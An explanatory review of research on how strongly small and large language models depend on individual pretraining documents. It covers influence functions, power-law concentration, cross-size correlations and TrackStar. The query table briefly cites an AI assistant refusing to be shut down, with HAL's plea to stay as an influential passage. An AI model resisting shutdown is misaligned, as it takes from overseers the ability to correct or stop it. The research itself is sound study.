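The joke has the largest drop. Its completion names Justin Bieber as prime minister and makes Nickelback the official government band. In the 810M model, an influential passage about Nickelback's Grammy nomination scored 2.570. Taken literally, that score means that adding one copy of the passage would make the whole joke 13 times as probable. The passage shown for the 52B model, a political satire about border controls on a Scottish island, would make it only 10% more probable.

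Many of the small model's high scores come from shared words. Its top passage for the paperclip plan is the word "paper" repeated over and over. A model that struggles to predict a particular word could benefit a lot from any text that contains it, whatever the text is about. The larger model presumably predicts these words better already, so a single passage helps it less.

These passages are illustrations, not a systematic measurement. The researchers left out passages whose influence was concentrated in the rough equivalent of two tokens or fewer, because such passages often looked irrelevant. For the clips problem, they also skipped five passages at 810M that mostly repeated tokens such as "add". At 52B, they sometimes chose a more interesting passage over the top one, using the second for the clips problem, the third for the binary search and the fourth for the paperclip plan.

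However, their choices don't seem to explain the drop. For the clips problem, the highest scores they give are 1.089 at 810M and 0.083 at 52B, a ratio of 13 instead of 5. For the binary search, the top passage at 52B after filtering scored 0.018, about an eighth of the 0.149 shown for the smaller model.

The scores are also not divided by the number of nats in the completion. This probably exaggerates the drop, because the same completion should contain more nats for the 810M model than for the larger one. For the short answer about inflation, a 2.2-fold difference in nats would account for the whole drop, which is plausible. The joke would need an implausible 27-fold difference.

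Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for each of two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same passages again. The passages had almost no influence on the translated queries at 810 million parameters, but their influence grew with model size. A document can therefore gain influence on text that shares only its meaning, even while it loses influence on text that shares its exact words.

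The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Ruis and colleagues averaged ratios over 50,000 documents per question, while the seven examples from Grosse and colleagues concern single passages near the top of the ranking, where accidental word matches can matter most. The studies also cover very different size ranges, with a fivefold increase in Ruis and colleagues and a 64-fold increase from a much weaker model in Grosse and colleagues. Influence could fall steeply between 810 million and 7 billion parameters and then rise for some kinds of answer.

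### Is influence more concentrated in the larger model?

To measure concentration, Ruis and colleagues looked at how quickly scores fall among the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question. The scores approximately follow a power law:

score at rank *r* = c × *r*^α

Here c is the score of the top document and α is negative. Plotting the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of the rank gives a straight line with slope α, and a steeper line means the scores are more concentrated in the top documents. The top document's score is 500^(−α) times the 500th document's. Dividing all of an answer's scores by its nats changes c but not α, so slopes are easier to compare between models than magnitudes.

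| Answers | Slope at 7B | Rank 1 ÷ rank 500 | Slope at 35B | Rank 1 ÷ rank 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical, correct | −0.36 | 9.4 | −0.36 | 9.4 |
| Mathematical, incorrect | −0.33 | 7.8 | −0.38 | 10.6 |
| Factual, correct | −0.34 | 8.3 | −0.32 | 7.3 |
| Factual, incorrect | −0.34 | 8.3 | −0.34 | 8.3 |

For correct answers, concentration hardly changes with size. The mathematical slope is the same in both models, and the factual slope changes by 0.02, less than the reported variation of 0.03 at 7B and 0.05 at 35B. The top ten documents hold about 7% of the influence of the top 500 when the slope is −0.36, and about 6% when it is −0.32. They would hold 2% if all 500 counted equally. The slope changes more for incorrect mathematical answers, but half of the questions used to calculate each model's mathematical slopes come from a task that the other model didn't do.

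Within the 35B model, influence is slightly more concentrated for correct mathematical answers than for correct factual ones (statistically significant at the 5% level). The evidence for this difference is weaker in the 7B model. One might expect influence to be more concentrated for factual answers if they came from a few key texts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times before it memorises it, which would spread the influence over more documents.

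The researchers also warn that the result could be noise. The steepest slope at 35B, −0.45, is for a question about the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92), and its top-ranked document is a web page about a lunar eclipse over the Phoenix Islands in 1946. No other question had an unrelated document in first place, but the researchers noticed seemingly irrelevant documents elsewhere in the 35B rankings and none in the 7B rankings. They argue that noise should affect factual and mathematical questions alike. That may not rule it out, because mathematical answers have lower scores overall, so a spurious score of a given size would stand out more and make the slope steeper.

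Influence is quite unevenly distributed across the whole ranking. In the 22B model, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of passages held between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. They call this measure crude because it ignores negative influence. Suppose one passage has an influence of 0.1, 100 others have 0.01 each, and another 100 have −0.01 each. The small effects cancel out, so the first passage accounts for the entire net effect. But it holds only 9% of the positive influence, so the measure can make influence look more spread out than it is. The figures cover only one model size, so they can't show whether the concentration changes with scale.

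The power laws in the two studies can be compared only after conversion. Grosse and colleagues fitted theirs to the top 500 of about 5 million passages in the 52B model, and their exponent describes how rare high scores are rather than how scores fall with rank. They also describe the exponent in two incompatible ways. In their formula, the share of passages with a score above *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α), which implies a rank slope of −1/α. But they also state that an exponent below 3 gives an infinite standard deviation, which is true only if *x*^(−α) describes the density of scores around *x*. In that case, the share above *x* is proportional to *x*^(−(α−1)), and the rank slope is −1/(α − 1).

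The two readings give very different slopes. For the completion "hydrogen and oxygen" after "Water is composed of", the exponent is 2.57. The formula gives a rank slope of −0.39, so the top passage would score 11 times as much as the 500th. The statement about standard deviations gives a slope of −0.64 and a ratio of 52. The second reading is probably intended, since the researchers apply it to specific queries.

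On that reading, the three queries with the heaviest tails have rank slopes of −0.91, −0.78 and −0.64, much steeper than the averages from Ruis and colleagues. Most of the other five have exponents between 3 and 5, equivalent to slopes between −0.5 and −0.25, a range that includes those averages. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the power law for two of the eight queries, including the one about water. Grosse and colleagues list exponents only for the 52B model, so the steeper slopes could come from the choice of queries as easily as from the size of the model.

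## Do the smaller and the larger model draw on the same documents?

The 7B and 35B models rely on largely different documents, judging by their influence scores. Ruis and colleagues compared the two models on the 36 questions they shared and found almost no correlation between a document's score in one model and its score in the other. However, the same kinds of source are influential in both models, and retraining experiments suggest that small and large models respond similarly to whole collections of text.

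### Almost no agreement on single documents

For each shared question, Ruis and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the two models' scores for the same 5 million documents. The correlation would be 1 if the scores rose and fell together in a perfect straight line, and 0 if they had no linear relationship. The average was 0.02. Correlations between different questions within one model provide a useful comparison for judging how low that is.

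| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 7B and 35B, same question (average of 36) | 0.02 |
| 7B and 35B, same slope question (average of 20) | 0.03 |
| 7B and 35B, capital of Belgium (the highest of the 36) | 0.19 |
| Two different slope questions, both at 7B (average) | 0.32 |
| Two different factual questions, both at 7B (average) | 0.06 |
| Two different factual questions, both at 35B (average) | 0.03 |

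For slope questions, the 7B model's scores for one question correlate far more strongly with its scores for another than with the 35B model's scores for the same question. The averages also imply a correlation between the models of only about 0.01 for the 16 shared factual questions, and about zero without Belgium. Two unrelated factual questions within one model seem to correlate more strongly than that, although the within-model averages may be slightly too high because the researchers left out pairs without a significant correlation when averaging by question type.

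The models usually worded their answers differently, so some of the disagreement between their scores must come from scoring different texts. Layout can also affect the scores. Two slope answers from the 7B model used the same procedure and reached the same result, −22, but one had fewer line breaks, and their scores correlated at only 0.55. The 7B model's scores for two unrelated answers, the chemical symbol for gold and the name of a housefly larva, correlated at 0.63, apparently because both answers were short and used quotation marks.

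The question about Belgium avoids this problem because both models gave exactly the same answer. Its correlation of 0.19 is the highest of the 36, as expected if differences in wording lowered the others, but it is still low. Scoring the same answer in both models for each question would show how much the wording matters.

### What a correlation over 5 million documents can miss

If xᵢ and yᵢ are document *i*'s scores in the two models, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, the Pearson correlation is:

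r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Doubling every score in one model doubles both the top and the bottom of this fraction, so *r* stays the same. The doubts about whether the two models' scores are on the same scale therefore don't affect *r*.

The correlation of 0.02 is probably not pure chance either, because with 5 million documents, two unrelated sets of scores would typically have a correlation within about 0.0004 of zero. But the relationship is negligible in practice. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one model's scores that the other model's scores can account for. That share is only 0.04% for a question with a correlation of 0.02, and 3.6% for Belgium.

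However, the models could have the same top documents even with a low correlation over all the documents. Almost all of the 5 million have tiny scores, and together these can affect the correlation more than the few high scores do. Suppose the same 500 documents have a score of 14 in both models, and the other 4,999,500 have scores scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1, unrelated between the models. The models then share all of their top 500 documents, but *r* is only 0.02.

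Ruis and colleagues report that the top 5% of positively ranked documents hold 20% of the positive influence, so most of the influence lies outside that 5%. The correlation between the two models' scores may therefore mostly reflect documents that hardly matter to either model. Counting how many of the top 500 documents the models share would be a more direct test. At least six documents that show how to calculate a slope reached the top 100 for both models.

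Errors in the scores would also lower the correlation. If only 2% of the variation in each model's scores reflected true influence, and the rest was unrelated error, *r* would be 0.02 even if the true influences were identical. The high correlations within each model don't rule this out. Two slope answers with nearly the same wording have nearly the same query gradient, so an error in the model's curvature estimate would affect both sets of scores similarly. The two models' errors would be largely unrelated to each other.

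Two 7B models trained separately on the same data would differ by chance, so the correlation between them would be a useful baseline. If it were also close to 0.02, size would explain little of the low correlation between the 7B and 35B models.

Rankings can agree more when only their ends are compared. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compared the ends of the rankings for four models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters and found "substantial but far from complete agreement". The exception was Gemma3-4B, whose lowest-ranked examples overlapped by 12.5% to 15.2% with the highest-ranked examples of the other three. The four models come from three different families, though, so size may not explain the disagreement.

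### The same kinds of source

Ruis and colleagues also checked which sources the top 50 documents came from. The numbers below show how many times more common each source was among those documents than in the pretraining data. StackExchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, many of them about programming and mathematics.

| Questions | Source | 7B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Maths and trivia | 27 | 16 |
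| Factual | Wikipedia | 5 | 6 |
| Mathematical | StackExchange | 50 | 62 |
| Mathematical | Maths and trivia | 24 | 21 |

The two most over-represented sources are the same in both models, even though many of the questions were different. This is compatible with a correlation near zero, because both models could draw heavily on StackExchange for slope questions while its individual pages have quite different scores for each model.

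The researchers connect the near-zero correlation to a finding by Grosse and colleagues that larger models rely on texts with a more abstract relation to the query. If that explained the difference between 7B and 35B, the larger model's top documents should look less superficially similar to the question. There is little sign of this in the labels that Command R+, a larger Cohere model, gave to the top 500 documents for each of the 20 slope questions. It used the label "superficial similarities" 2,222 times for the 7B model and 2,291 times for the 35B model, and the label for other types of maths 10,787 times for 7B and 11,104 times for 35B.

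These labels are rough. The researchers discarded one, "reasoning traces", because Command R+ applied it to almost every document. A change in abstraction could also be hard to see for slope questions, since a page about slopes usually shares both words and a method with the question.

### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues found a much clearer change between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The passages they show for four queries illustrate it.

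| Query | Influential passage at 810M | Influential passage at 52B |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant refuses to be shut down | A history of Anglican churches that were used to "existing" without a local bishop | A spaceship's computer, Hal, asks its crew why they can't stay |
| A word problem about selling clips | A legal dispute about the clips securing a lift | A calculation of the average number of friends in a group |
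| Code for a binary search, with meaningless variable names | A text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A binary search written in Java |
| An AI assistant rejects a trade between helpfulness and harmlessness | A comment that contains the phrase "a race to the bottom" | An article on how to design an AI agent's objectives |

In the smaller model, the link is usually a word or phrase, such as the mention of clips in the lift dispute, which has nothing to do with arithmetic. In the larger model, the link is a theme or a method. The passage about friends doesn't mention clips, but it works through a sum step by step. The binary search, which finds an item by repeatedly halving a sorted list, is a particularly good test because the researchers had removed the helpful names from the code. A model could recognise it only from its structure.

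The change extends beyond these examples. For the shutdown query, all of the top 20 passages at 810M shared short strings of words with the query, and few if any were related in meaning. For the joke about Canada's prime minister, all of the top 50 at 810M contained keywords such as "Nickelback", while the top 50 at 52B included political satire, fake news and parodies. Those two lists seem unlikely to overlap much, so they are better evidence that the top documents differ than a correlation over the whole sample is.

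However, the contrast is less complete than it looks in the table. The 810M model's top 100 passages for the binary search query still included real code, though it was less closely related to the query. For the 52B model, the researchers skipped two higher-ranked passages to show the Java search, but those were also relevant code.

A likely explanation is that a document influences a response when both change the same parameters, and which parameters a text changes depends on what the model represents as it reads. If a small model mostly represents words and short phrases, only a text with the same words will change the same parameters. A larger model may represent something like a plea to stay, which can link Hal's conversation with the crew to an assistant's refusal to be shut down. In line with this, Grosse and colleagues found that the most abstract links were concentrated in the middle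 layers, while influence in the lower and upper layers was closer to the wording.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared models' predictions with n-gram probabilities, which depend only on how often short sequences of words occur in the training data. It covered more than 1,400 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All the models went through similar phases, first matching the frequencies of single words and then those of longer and longer sequences. But the larger models moved further away from the frequencies of the shortest sequences. This suggests that small models rely more on local patterns of words, though it doesn't show which documents a model depends on.

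### Influence across languages

In a translation experiment, Grosse and colleagues found that English passages influenced Korean and Turkish queries more as model size increased. This is the best evidence that larger models rely on more than shared words. The influence grew gradually across models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The 7B and 35B models fall within this range, so the 35B model may well use foreign-language documents more than the 7B model does. However, the experiment included only two queries.

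Ruis and colleagues also found answers in non-English documents, eight times for the 7B model and four times for the 35B model. For the question about the world's tallest mountain, one such document was a Portuguese news report about a 19-year-old American who had climbed Everest. The counts look like the opposite trend, but they draw no conclusion from them. They noticed these documents only when a keyword happened to match, and the 35B model also had more obscure questions.

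### Simple facts are an exception

Some queries show no move towards abstraction. When the prompt is "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion is "the Consumer Price Index", the passages shown at 810M and 52B both name the index. Grosse and colleagues report that the top 100 passages for simple factual queries often contain the necessary information at every model size. The name of a price index can't be inferred from a general theme, so it makes sense that texts containing the name remain important.

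The models could still use different documents. The passage for the smaller model reads like notes from an economics textbook, while the one for the larger model is a jumble of quiz questions and definitions. Both passages state the same fact. If hundreds of pages state it, two models can learn it equally well even if the pages' scores differ greatly between them.

### Whole datasets have similar effects across sizes

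In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) retrained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets, instead of estimating the influence of single documents. Six datasets were samples of existing collections, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific articles. The other four came from methods for selecting useful training text, including one that the researchers had reversed to select harmful text. They measured each model's loss on six test sets.

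The test losses of the small models generally correlated strongly with those of the 760M models trained on the same ten datasets, which means that data that helps a small model tends to help a large one too. This held even for 57M models, which used 175 times less training compute than the 760M models. The correlations were consistently high on four of the six test sets, but lower on SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, and TriviaQA, which asks trivia questions. The mismatch was greatest for the 40M models.

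The small models' losses could be used to predict the effect of the data even on tasks the models were bad at. On HellaSwag, where a model has to choose the right ending for a short text, some small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still rose and fell with those of the 760M models. Loss can fall when the right answer becomes slightly more probable, long before the model starts choosing it.

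The agreement also extended to many individual test questions. On HellaSwag, the losses of small and large models correlated well for the great majority of questions, but this was less common on SQuAD. A SQuAD passage contains the answer, so the model doesn't need to remember it, and the weaker agreement there doesn't show that small and large models learn facts from different data. Such a difference might explain the results on TriviaQA.

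There were only ten datasets, and they were very different. If one dataset is deliberately bad and another consists of books, the same one is likely to be better for a given task at any model size. This is less likely when two datasets are similar.

### Small models can help choose data for larger ones

Khaddaj and colleagues also scored individual training examples with TRAK, a method related to influence functions that compresses gradients to save compute. They used models with 125 million, 350 million and 760 million parameters to score 80 million pieces of text by their effect on a whole test set, then trained 760M models on the best-scoring text. Data chosen with any of the three scoring models gave much better results than random data, and the benefit began to shrink only when the scoring model's compute fell to a quarter of the 760M model's.

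The texts with the best scores for SQuAD also seem to share a question-and-answer format. The published excerpts include questions and answers about reincarnation for the 125M model, a quiz about Australia for the 350M model, and a list of questions about a city council for the 760M model. These are random samples from the top of each ranking, so they can't show whether the rankings contain the same documents. But they do suggest that the format was useful for all three models, whatever the subject.

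The agreement went further for image classifiers, where the most helpful and most harmful training images for a given test image largely overlapped across model sizes. The researchers also tested how well the scores predicted the largest model's losses after training on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the correlation with the actual losses was 0.21 for the largest model's own scores and 0.19 for scores from models as much as 1,000 times smaller. Both correlations are low, so even the largest model's own scores failed to predict most of the differences in loss, but using a small model's scores lowered the correlation by only about 10%.

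### Why the two results can both be true

An invented example shows how models can disagree about single documents and still agree about whole datasets. Suppose that each document's effect on an answer has two parts. One depends on the kind of document, such as a Wikipedia article or a StackExchange page, and is the same in both models. The other is specific to the document and unrelated between the models. The kinds have a standard deviation of 1, and the document-specific parts have a standard deviation of 7. The correlation between the models' scores for single documents is then:

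1² / (1² + 7²) = 1/50 = 0.02

This is the same as the average that Ruis and colleagues found. Now take the average effect of 10,000 documents of each kind. The document-specific parts mostly cancel out, and their standard deviation falls from 7 to 0.07. The correlation between the models' averages is:

1² / (1² + 0.07²) = 0.995

The kinds of document that help are almost identical for the two models, but one model's score for a single page doesn't help predict the other's. The document-specific part of the scores could reflect a real difference between the models, errors in the scores, or both. The calculation would give the same result in each case.

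One could test this explanation by adding up Ruis and colleagues' scores within each source or topic, then correlating the totals between the two models. Their figures for StackExchange, Wikipedia and trivia already give it some support, but they cover only the top of the rankings and a few broad sources.

The evidence also differs in reliability. Khaddaj and colleagues measured the losses of models they trained on each dataset, so their comparisons contain no error from influence functions. The correlation of 0.02, however, is between two sets of estimates, and errors in either would lower it.

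The model sizes don't overlap either. The largest language model that Khaddaj and colleagues trained, at 760 million parameters, is slightly smaller than the smallest one that Grosse and colleagues studied. Their results could therefore hold for small models that all rely on shared words, but not for models that use more abstract links. Their larger models also trained on more text, from less than 1 billion tokens for the smallest to about 16 billion for the largest. This probably makes the agreement more impressive, since it held despite differences in both model size and training data.

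A small model may therefore be a reasonable guide to which sources to include in a larger model's training data, but it would be a poor guide to which page the larger model learned a particular fact from.

### Larger models may use the same data at different times

Two models can also differ in when they benefit from a document. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, studied this in six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens from the same corpus. They defined a training example's contribution by how much closer it moves the model to its final parameters. For a whole batch of examples, which changes the parameters from θ to θ + Δ, the contribution is:

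‖θ* − θ‖² − ‖θ* − (θ + Δ)‖² = 2Δᵀ(θ* − θ) − ‖Δ‖²

Here θ* stands for the final parameters. If a model had one parameter that started at 4 and ended training at 10, a step from 4 to 5 would reduce the squared distance from 36 to 25 and so contribute 11. A step from 4 to 3 would contribute −13. The researchers used saved versions of the models to estimate each example's share of the training steps.

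The models went through broadly similar phases, but the larger ones often reached them earlier. In the 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models, difficult texts contributed most in the middle of training. In the 1.4B model, the share of the total contribution from the most difficult fifth of texts rose from about 20% to about 25%. The 12B model showed the same pattern more weakly. In the 70M and 160M models, difficult texts gained importance only towards the end of training.

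Subject matter showed a similar delay. In models with at least 410 million parameters, scientific and technical texts were common among the lowest contributors in the earlier stages and less common later. In the two smallest models, their share of the lowest contributors was still rising near the end. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models may go through the same phases more slowly. The highest contributors showed no single trend in subject matter across all six sizes.

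Contributions also tended to be smaller in larger models, but this doesn't mean that a larger model's answers depend less on each document. Nishida and colleagues point out that part of the difference may come from the models' learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the parameters. More fundamentally, contributions measure movement toward the final parameters, which is not the same as making a particular answer more probable. When the researchers instead measured effects on specific subjects in the 1.4B model, the results depended on the subject, and the shift from literature to science no longer appeared consistently.

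The scores from Ruis and colleagues would show little about differences in when the two models learned from documents, because influence functions are computed from the finished model and don't account for when it saw each document. If the 35B model was ready to learn from difficult texts earlier than the 7B model, it could have learned more from those that appeared early in training. Since the sample covers every stage of pretraining, comparing the two models' scores separately for early and late documents might show traces of this.

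## Does the larger model draw on fewer identifiable documents?

For slope questions, the answer depends on whether one counts distinct documents or documents per answer. Ruis and colleagues found 18 different documents showing how to calculate a slope near the top of the 7B model's rankings, and only 8 near the top of the 35B model's. But the average answer from the 35B model had more of these documents in its ranking, because the same few recurred across answers. For facts, their counts seem to suggest that documents containing the answer become harder to find as a model grows, but the two models were asked mostly different questions. Chang and colleagues gave the same questions to three other models and found the opposite trend.

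### Searching for the answers to factual questions

Ruis and colleagues looked for documents that contain the answer to each question. They first divided each document's score by the size of its gradient and ranked the documents again, to reduce noise. Then they listed keywords for each question, such as "tallest", "Mount Everest" and "8848" for the question about the world's tallest mountain, and read every document in the top 100 that contained one. They also had Command R+ check each of the top 500 documents and read the ones it flagged.

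| | 7B | 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with an answer in the top 500 | 22 of 40 (55%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Total appearances of answers to factual questions | 30 | 15 |
| Total appearances of answers to mathematical questions | 2 | 0 |

Some of these documents are obviously relevant. For the question about the tallest mountain, the documents ranked 1, 4, 6 and 7 for the 7B model contained the answer, and the top one was a trivia list that included the same question. When the 35B model named the larva of a housefly, a pest-control company's page about maggots ranked sixth.

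Ruis and colleagues attribute the fall from 55% to 30% to the 35B model's more obscure questions, rather than to less dependence on documents that contain the answer. The rates can't rule this out, because they cover each model's full set of 40 factual questions, and only 16 of those were the same for both models. Suppose the search found answers to 8 of those 16 in both models' rankings. It would then have found answers to 14 of the 7B model's other 24 questions and 4 of the 35B model's other 24, so the choice of questions would account for the whole gap.

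### A second count that seems to reverse the result

The researchers also searched a random subset of the 5 million documents to check whether answers were present but ranked low. Together, the searches found 73 documents that answered one of the 7B model's factual questions, of which 35 (48%) ranked in the top 1,000, or top 0.02%. For the 35B model, they found 17 such documents, of which 15 (88%) ranked in the top 1,000. Based on these figures, the larger model seems much better at ranking answers highly.

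This comparison is no more reliable than the first, because the researchers searched all of the top 500 but only a sample of the rest. If the sample was 1% of the lower-ranked documents, the 38 lower-ranked answers found for the 7B model would represent about 3,800, and the 2 found for the 35B model about 200. The share of answers in the top 1,000 would then be about 1% for the 7B model and 7% for the 35B model, instead of 48% and 88%.

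Even a complete search would favour the model with the more obscure questions. If only three documents answer a question, all three can rank in the top 1,000, but if 3,000 documents answer it, at least 2,000 of them must rank lower, however much the model learned from them.

The lower-ranked documents help explain the first result. If the researchers searched similar amounts of text for both models, finding 38 answers for the 7B model and 2 for the 35B model suggests that the 35B model's questions were much more obscure. The 16 shared questions would give a fairer comparison, especially if both models' rankings were for the same wording of the answer.

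For mathematical questions, answers were rarely influential even when they were in the sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found the result of at least one step in a document outside the top 500. One question needed the equation 5 + 4 = 9, which appeared in a post, ranked 2,140th, about a number puzzle. They found one more complete answer for the 7B model, split between two documents that ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million. The documents that a reader can recognise as useful for mathematical questions more often show a method than an answer.

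### Fewer slope documents, but more of them per answer

Slope questions allow a better comparison because both models had the same 20 questions. Ruis and colleagues looked through the top 100 documents for each question to find procedural documents, which show how to calculate a slope. They found 20 different ones, 7 with code and 13 with equations. One contains a JavaScript function that divides the difference between two y-coordinates by the difference between the x-coordinates. Another is a multiple-choice question whose correct option is the same formula.

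| Procedural documents in the top 100 | 7B | 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Total appearances | 38 | 51 |
| Different documents | 18 | 8 |
| Average appearances per question | 1.9 | 2.55 |
| Average appearances per document | 2.1 | 6.4 |

The 35B model therefore draws on fewer of these documents than the 7B model across the whole set of questions, but on about a third more for each answer. A typical document in its group appears for six questions, compared with two for the 7B model.

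The two groups also overlap. The 7B model's group has 18 documents and the 35B model's has eight, but there are only 20 different documents in total, so at least six of the 35B model's eight must also be in the 7B model's group. If the researchers found all 20 in these two sets of rankings, exactly six are in both groups, 12 are only in the 7B model's, and two are only in the 35B model's. This is far more overlap than the near-zero correlation between the two models' scores would suggest.

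The number of different documents may be smaller at 35B because the larger model words its answers more uniformly. Each score reflects the wording of an answer as well as its numbers, so answers that differ only in their numbers have similar document rankings. If the 35B model wrote all 20 answers to the same template, the same two or three procedural documents might appear every time. The number of different documents would then fall even if each answer still depended on as many documents as at 7B. A uniform template could come from a well-learned procedure, but it could also be a style acquired during fine-tuning.

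Procedural documents also fill only a small share of the 2,000 places in the top 100 lists for 20 questions, 1.9% at 7B and 2.6% at 35B. Other documents fill the rest, including a few at 35B that seem irrelevant.

Command R+ found far more procedural documents than the manual search did when it labelled the top 500 for each question. Among these 10,000 question-document pairs, it used the label for code that calculates the slope between two numbers 1,633 times for the 7B model and 1,150 times for the 35B model. Either it used the label too freely or the manual search missed many documents. If its errors were similar for both models, the larger model drew less on code for this task. It may have drawn more on written mathematics instead, since the count for maths that calculates the slope of an equation rose from 2,921 to 3,745.

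### Do similar questions depend on the same documents?

If a model has learned a general method from certain documents, those documents should influence its answers to every question that uses the method. Ruis and colleagues tested this by correlating the influence scores of all 5 million documents between pairs of questions. Because slope questions share many words, they also compared them with the control questions.

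For the 7B model, the correlation averaged 0.32 between different slope questions, but only 0.05 between a slope question and the control that gives the slope as −22. Shared vocabulary therefore can't explain most of the similarity between slope questions.

Controls can correlate even when they involve no calculation. The 7B model's answers about 21 children on a bus and 132 marbles in a jar had a correlation of 0.38. At 35B, a control about the slope of a line and another about two bananas on a tree had a correlation of 0.35, although the model answered one with a long explanation and the other with a single sentence. Most of that correlation came from documents with negative influence.

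The researchers then applied a stricter test to each type of mathematical question. They found the highest correlation between any question of that type and any question that didn't involve reasoning, then counted how many of the 190 pairs among the type's 20 questions had a higher correlation.

| Questions | Model | Pairs above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 7B | 120 of 190 (63%) |
| Slope | 35B | 138 of 190 (73%) |
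| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 (44%) |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 (18%) |

Only 5 of 780 pairs of factual questions passed a similar test at 7B, and none did at 35B. This fits the idea that each fact depends on its own documents, while a method can depend on the same documents every time.

Linear equations are an exception among the mathematical tasks. Their average correlation was 0.16, not far above the 0.10 between the 35B model's mathematical controls. Ruis and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to superficial similarities. They connect this to the model's weaker grasp of the task, since it reached 80% accuracy only when they restricted the questions to those with positive solutions. So a larger model doesn't necessarily reuse the same procedural documents whenever it does mathematics.

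Only the slope questions allow a comparison between sizes, and the increase from 120 to 138 pairs is weak evidence. The threshold differed between the models, and the pairs are far from independent because each question belongs to 19 of them. More uniform wording at 35B could also have both caused the increase and reduced the number of procedural documents. Scoring only the numbers in each answer would help separate the method from the wording. The researchers noticed that the numbers seemed to have little effect on the correlations, and suggest that attention layers, which their scores exclude, may determine the numbers.

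### TrackStar: ranking documents for thousands of facts

Chang and colleagues used the same 5,415 facts for models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which avoided the problem of unequal questions. All three models trained on the same text in the same order. The facts ranged from obscure to very common. For each one, they looked for documents that influenced the correct answer, even when the model would have answered differently.

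Their method, TrackStar, compares gradients, as influence functions do, but adjusts them differently. For a question or a training passage *z*, it calculates:

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on *z*. V is the typical squared size of each parameter's gradient, so dividing by √V stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating. P is a random projection, which compresses billions of numbers into 65,536 while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients. The researchers can then store the result for each passage and reuse it for every question.

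R describes which patterns are common in the compressed gradients, and multiplying by R^(−1/2) makes those patterns count for less. The researchers calculate R partly from the questions because every question about a birthplace has the same template ("was born in the city of"), and passages that merely resemble the template would otherwise rank too highly.

Finally, TrackStar takes the cosine similarity between the question and the passage:

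score = G(question) · G(passage) / (‖G(question)‖ ‖G(passage)‖)

Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors, which proved essential for good results, stops long passages from ranking highly just because their gradients are large. But the score then runs from −1 to 1 and no longer estimates how much a passage changes the answer's log-probability. TrackStar can therefore compare which passages rank highly at different model sizes, but not how much each one affects the answer.

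### Documents that state the fact rank higher in larger models

The researchers first ranked 19.6 million sentences from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. On average, 2.5 of these sentences entailed each fact. The researchers measured how highly the entailing sentences ranked using the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average over all facts of 1 divided by the rank of the first entailing sentence. If the first entailing sentences for three facts are at ranks 1, 4 and 20, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.43.

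The MRR rose with model size and as each model trained on more text, reaching 0.365 for the 8B model. Chang and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that larger and longer-trained models "rely more on training examples that actually imply individual facts".

The larger models answered more of the factual questions correctly (16.3%, 28.0% and 32.4%, from smallest to largest model), but this probably doesn't explain the increase in MRR. Within the 8B model, the MRR was slightly lower for facts it got right (0.358) than for facts it got wrong (0.379).

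The compression doesn't seem to explain the increase either. When the researchers kept more numbers per gradient, the results for the two smaller models began to level off at around 65,536, while the 8B model's were still improving. The compression therefore probably hurt the largest model's results the most, and the real increase may be bigger than the measured one. The increase could still come from better models having less noisy gradients, which would make entailing sentences easier for the method to find even if the models didn't depend on them more.

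This is better evidence about recognisability than the fall from 55% to 30%, because the facts were the same for every model. It doesn't show that larger models depend on fewer documents, though, because the MRR uses only the first entailing sentence and doesn't measure how many others a model depends on. The largest model was also only slightly bigger than the 7B model that Ruis and colleagues studied, so the trend might not continue up to 35B.

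### Stating a fact is different from changing the answer

Chang and colleagues used a test they call tail-patching to check whether highly ranked passages affect a model. For each of the top ten passages, they started from the finished model, trained it for one more step on that passage, and measured the change in the correct answer's probability. They then averaged the ten changes. The test measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, not of leaving it out from the start.

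They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model. BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with the question and answer, giving rare words more weight. They ran the comparison on the Wikipedia sentences and on C4, the 365 million web passages on which the models had trained.

| Text searched | Method | MRR | Facts with an entailing text in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
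|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 77% | +0.41% |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 0.365 | 50% | +0.90% |
| C4 | BM25 | 0.687 | 85% | +0.83% |
| C4 | TrackStar | 0.338 | 52% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact, but the texts TrackStar found changed the answer more than twice as much. Counting the documents that state a fact therefore misses much of what an answer depends on, even in the 8B model.

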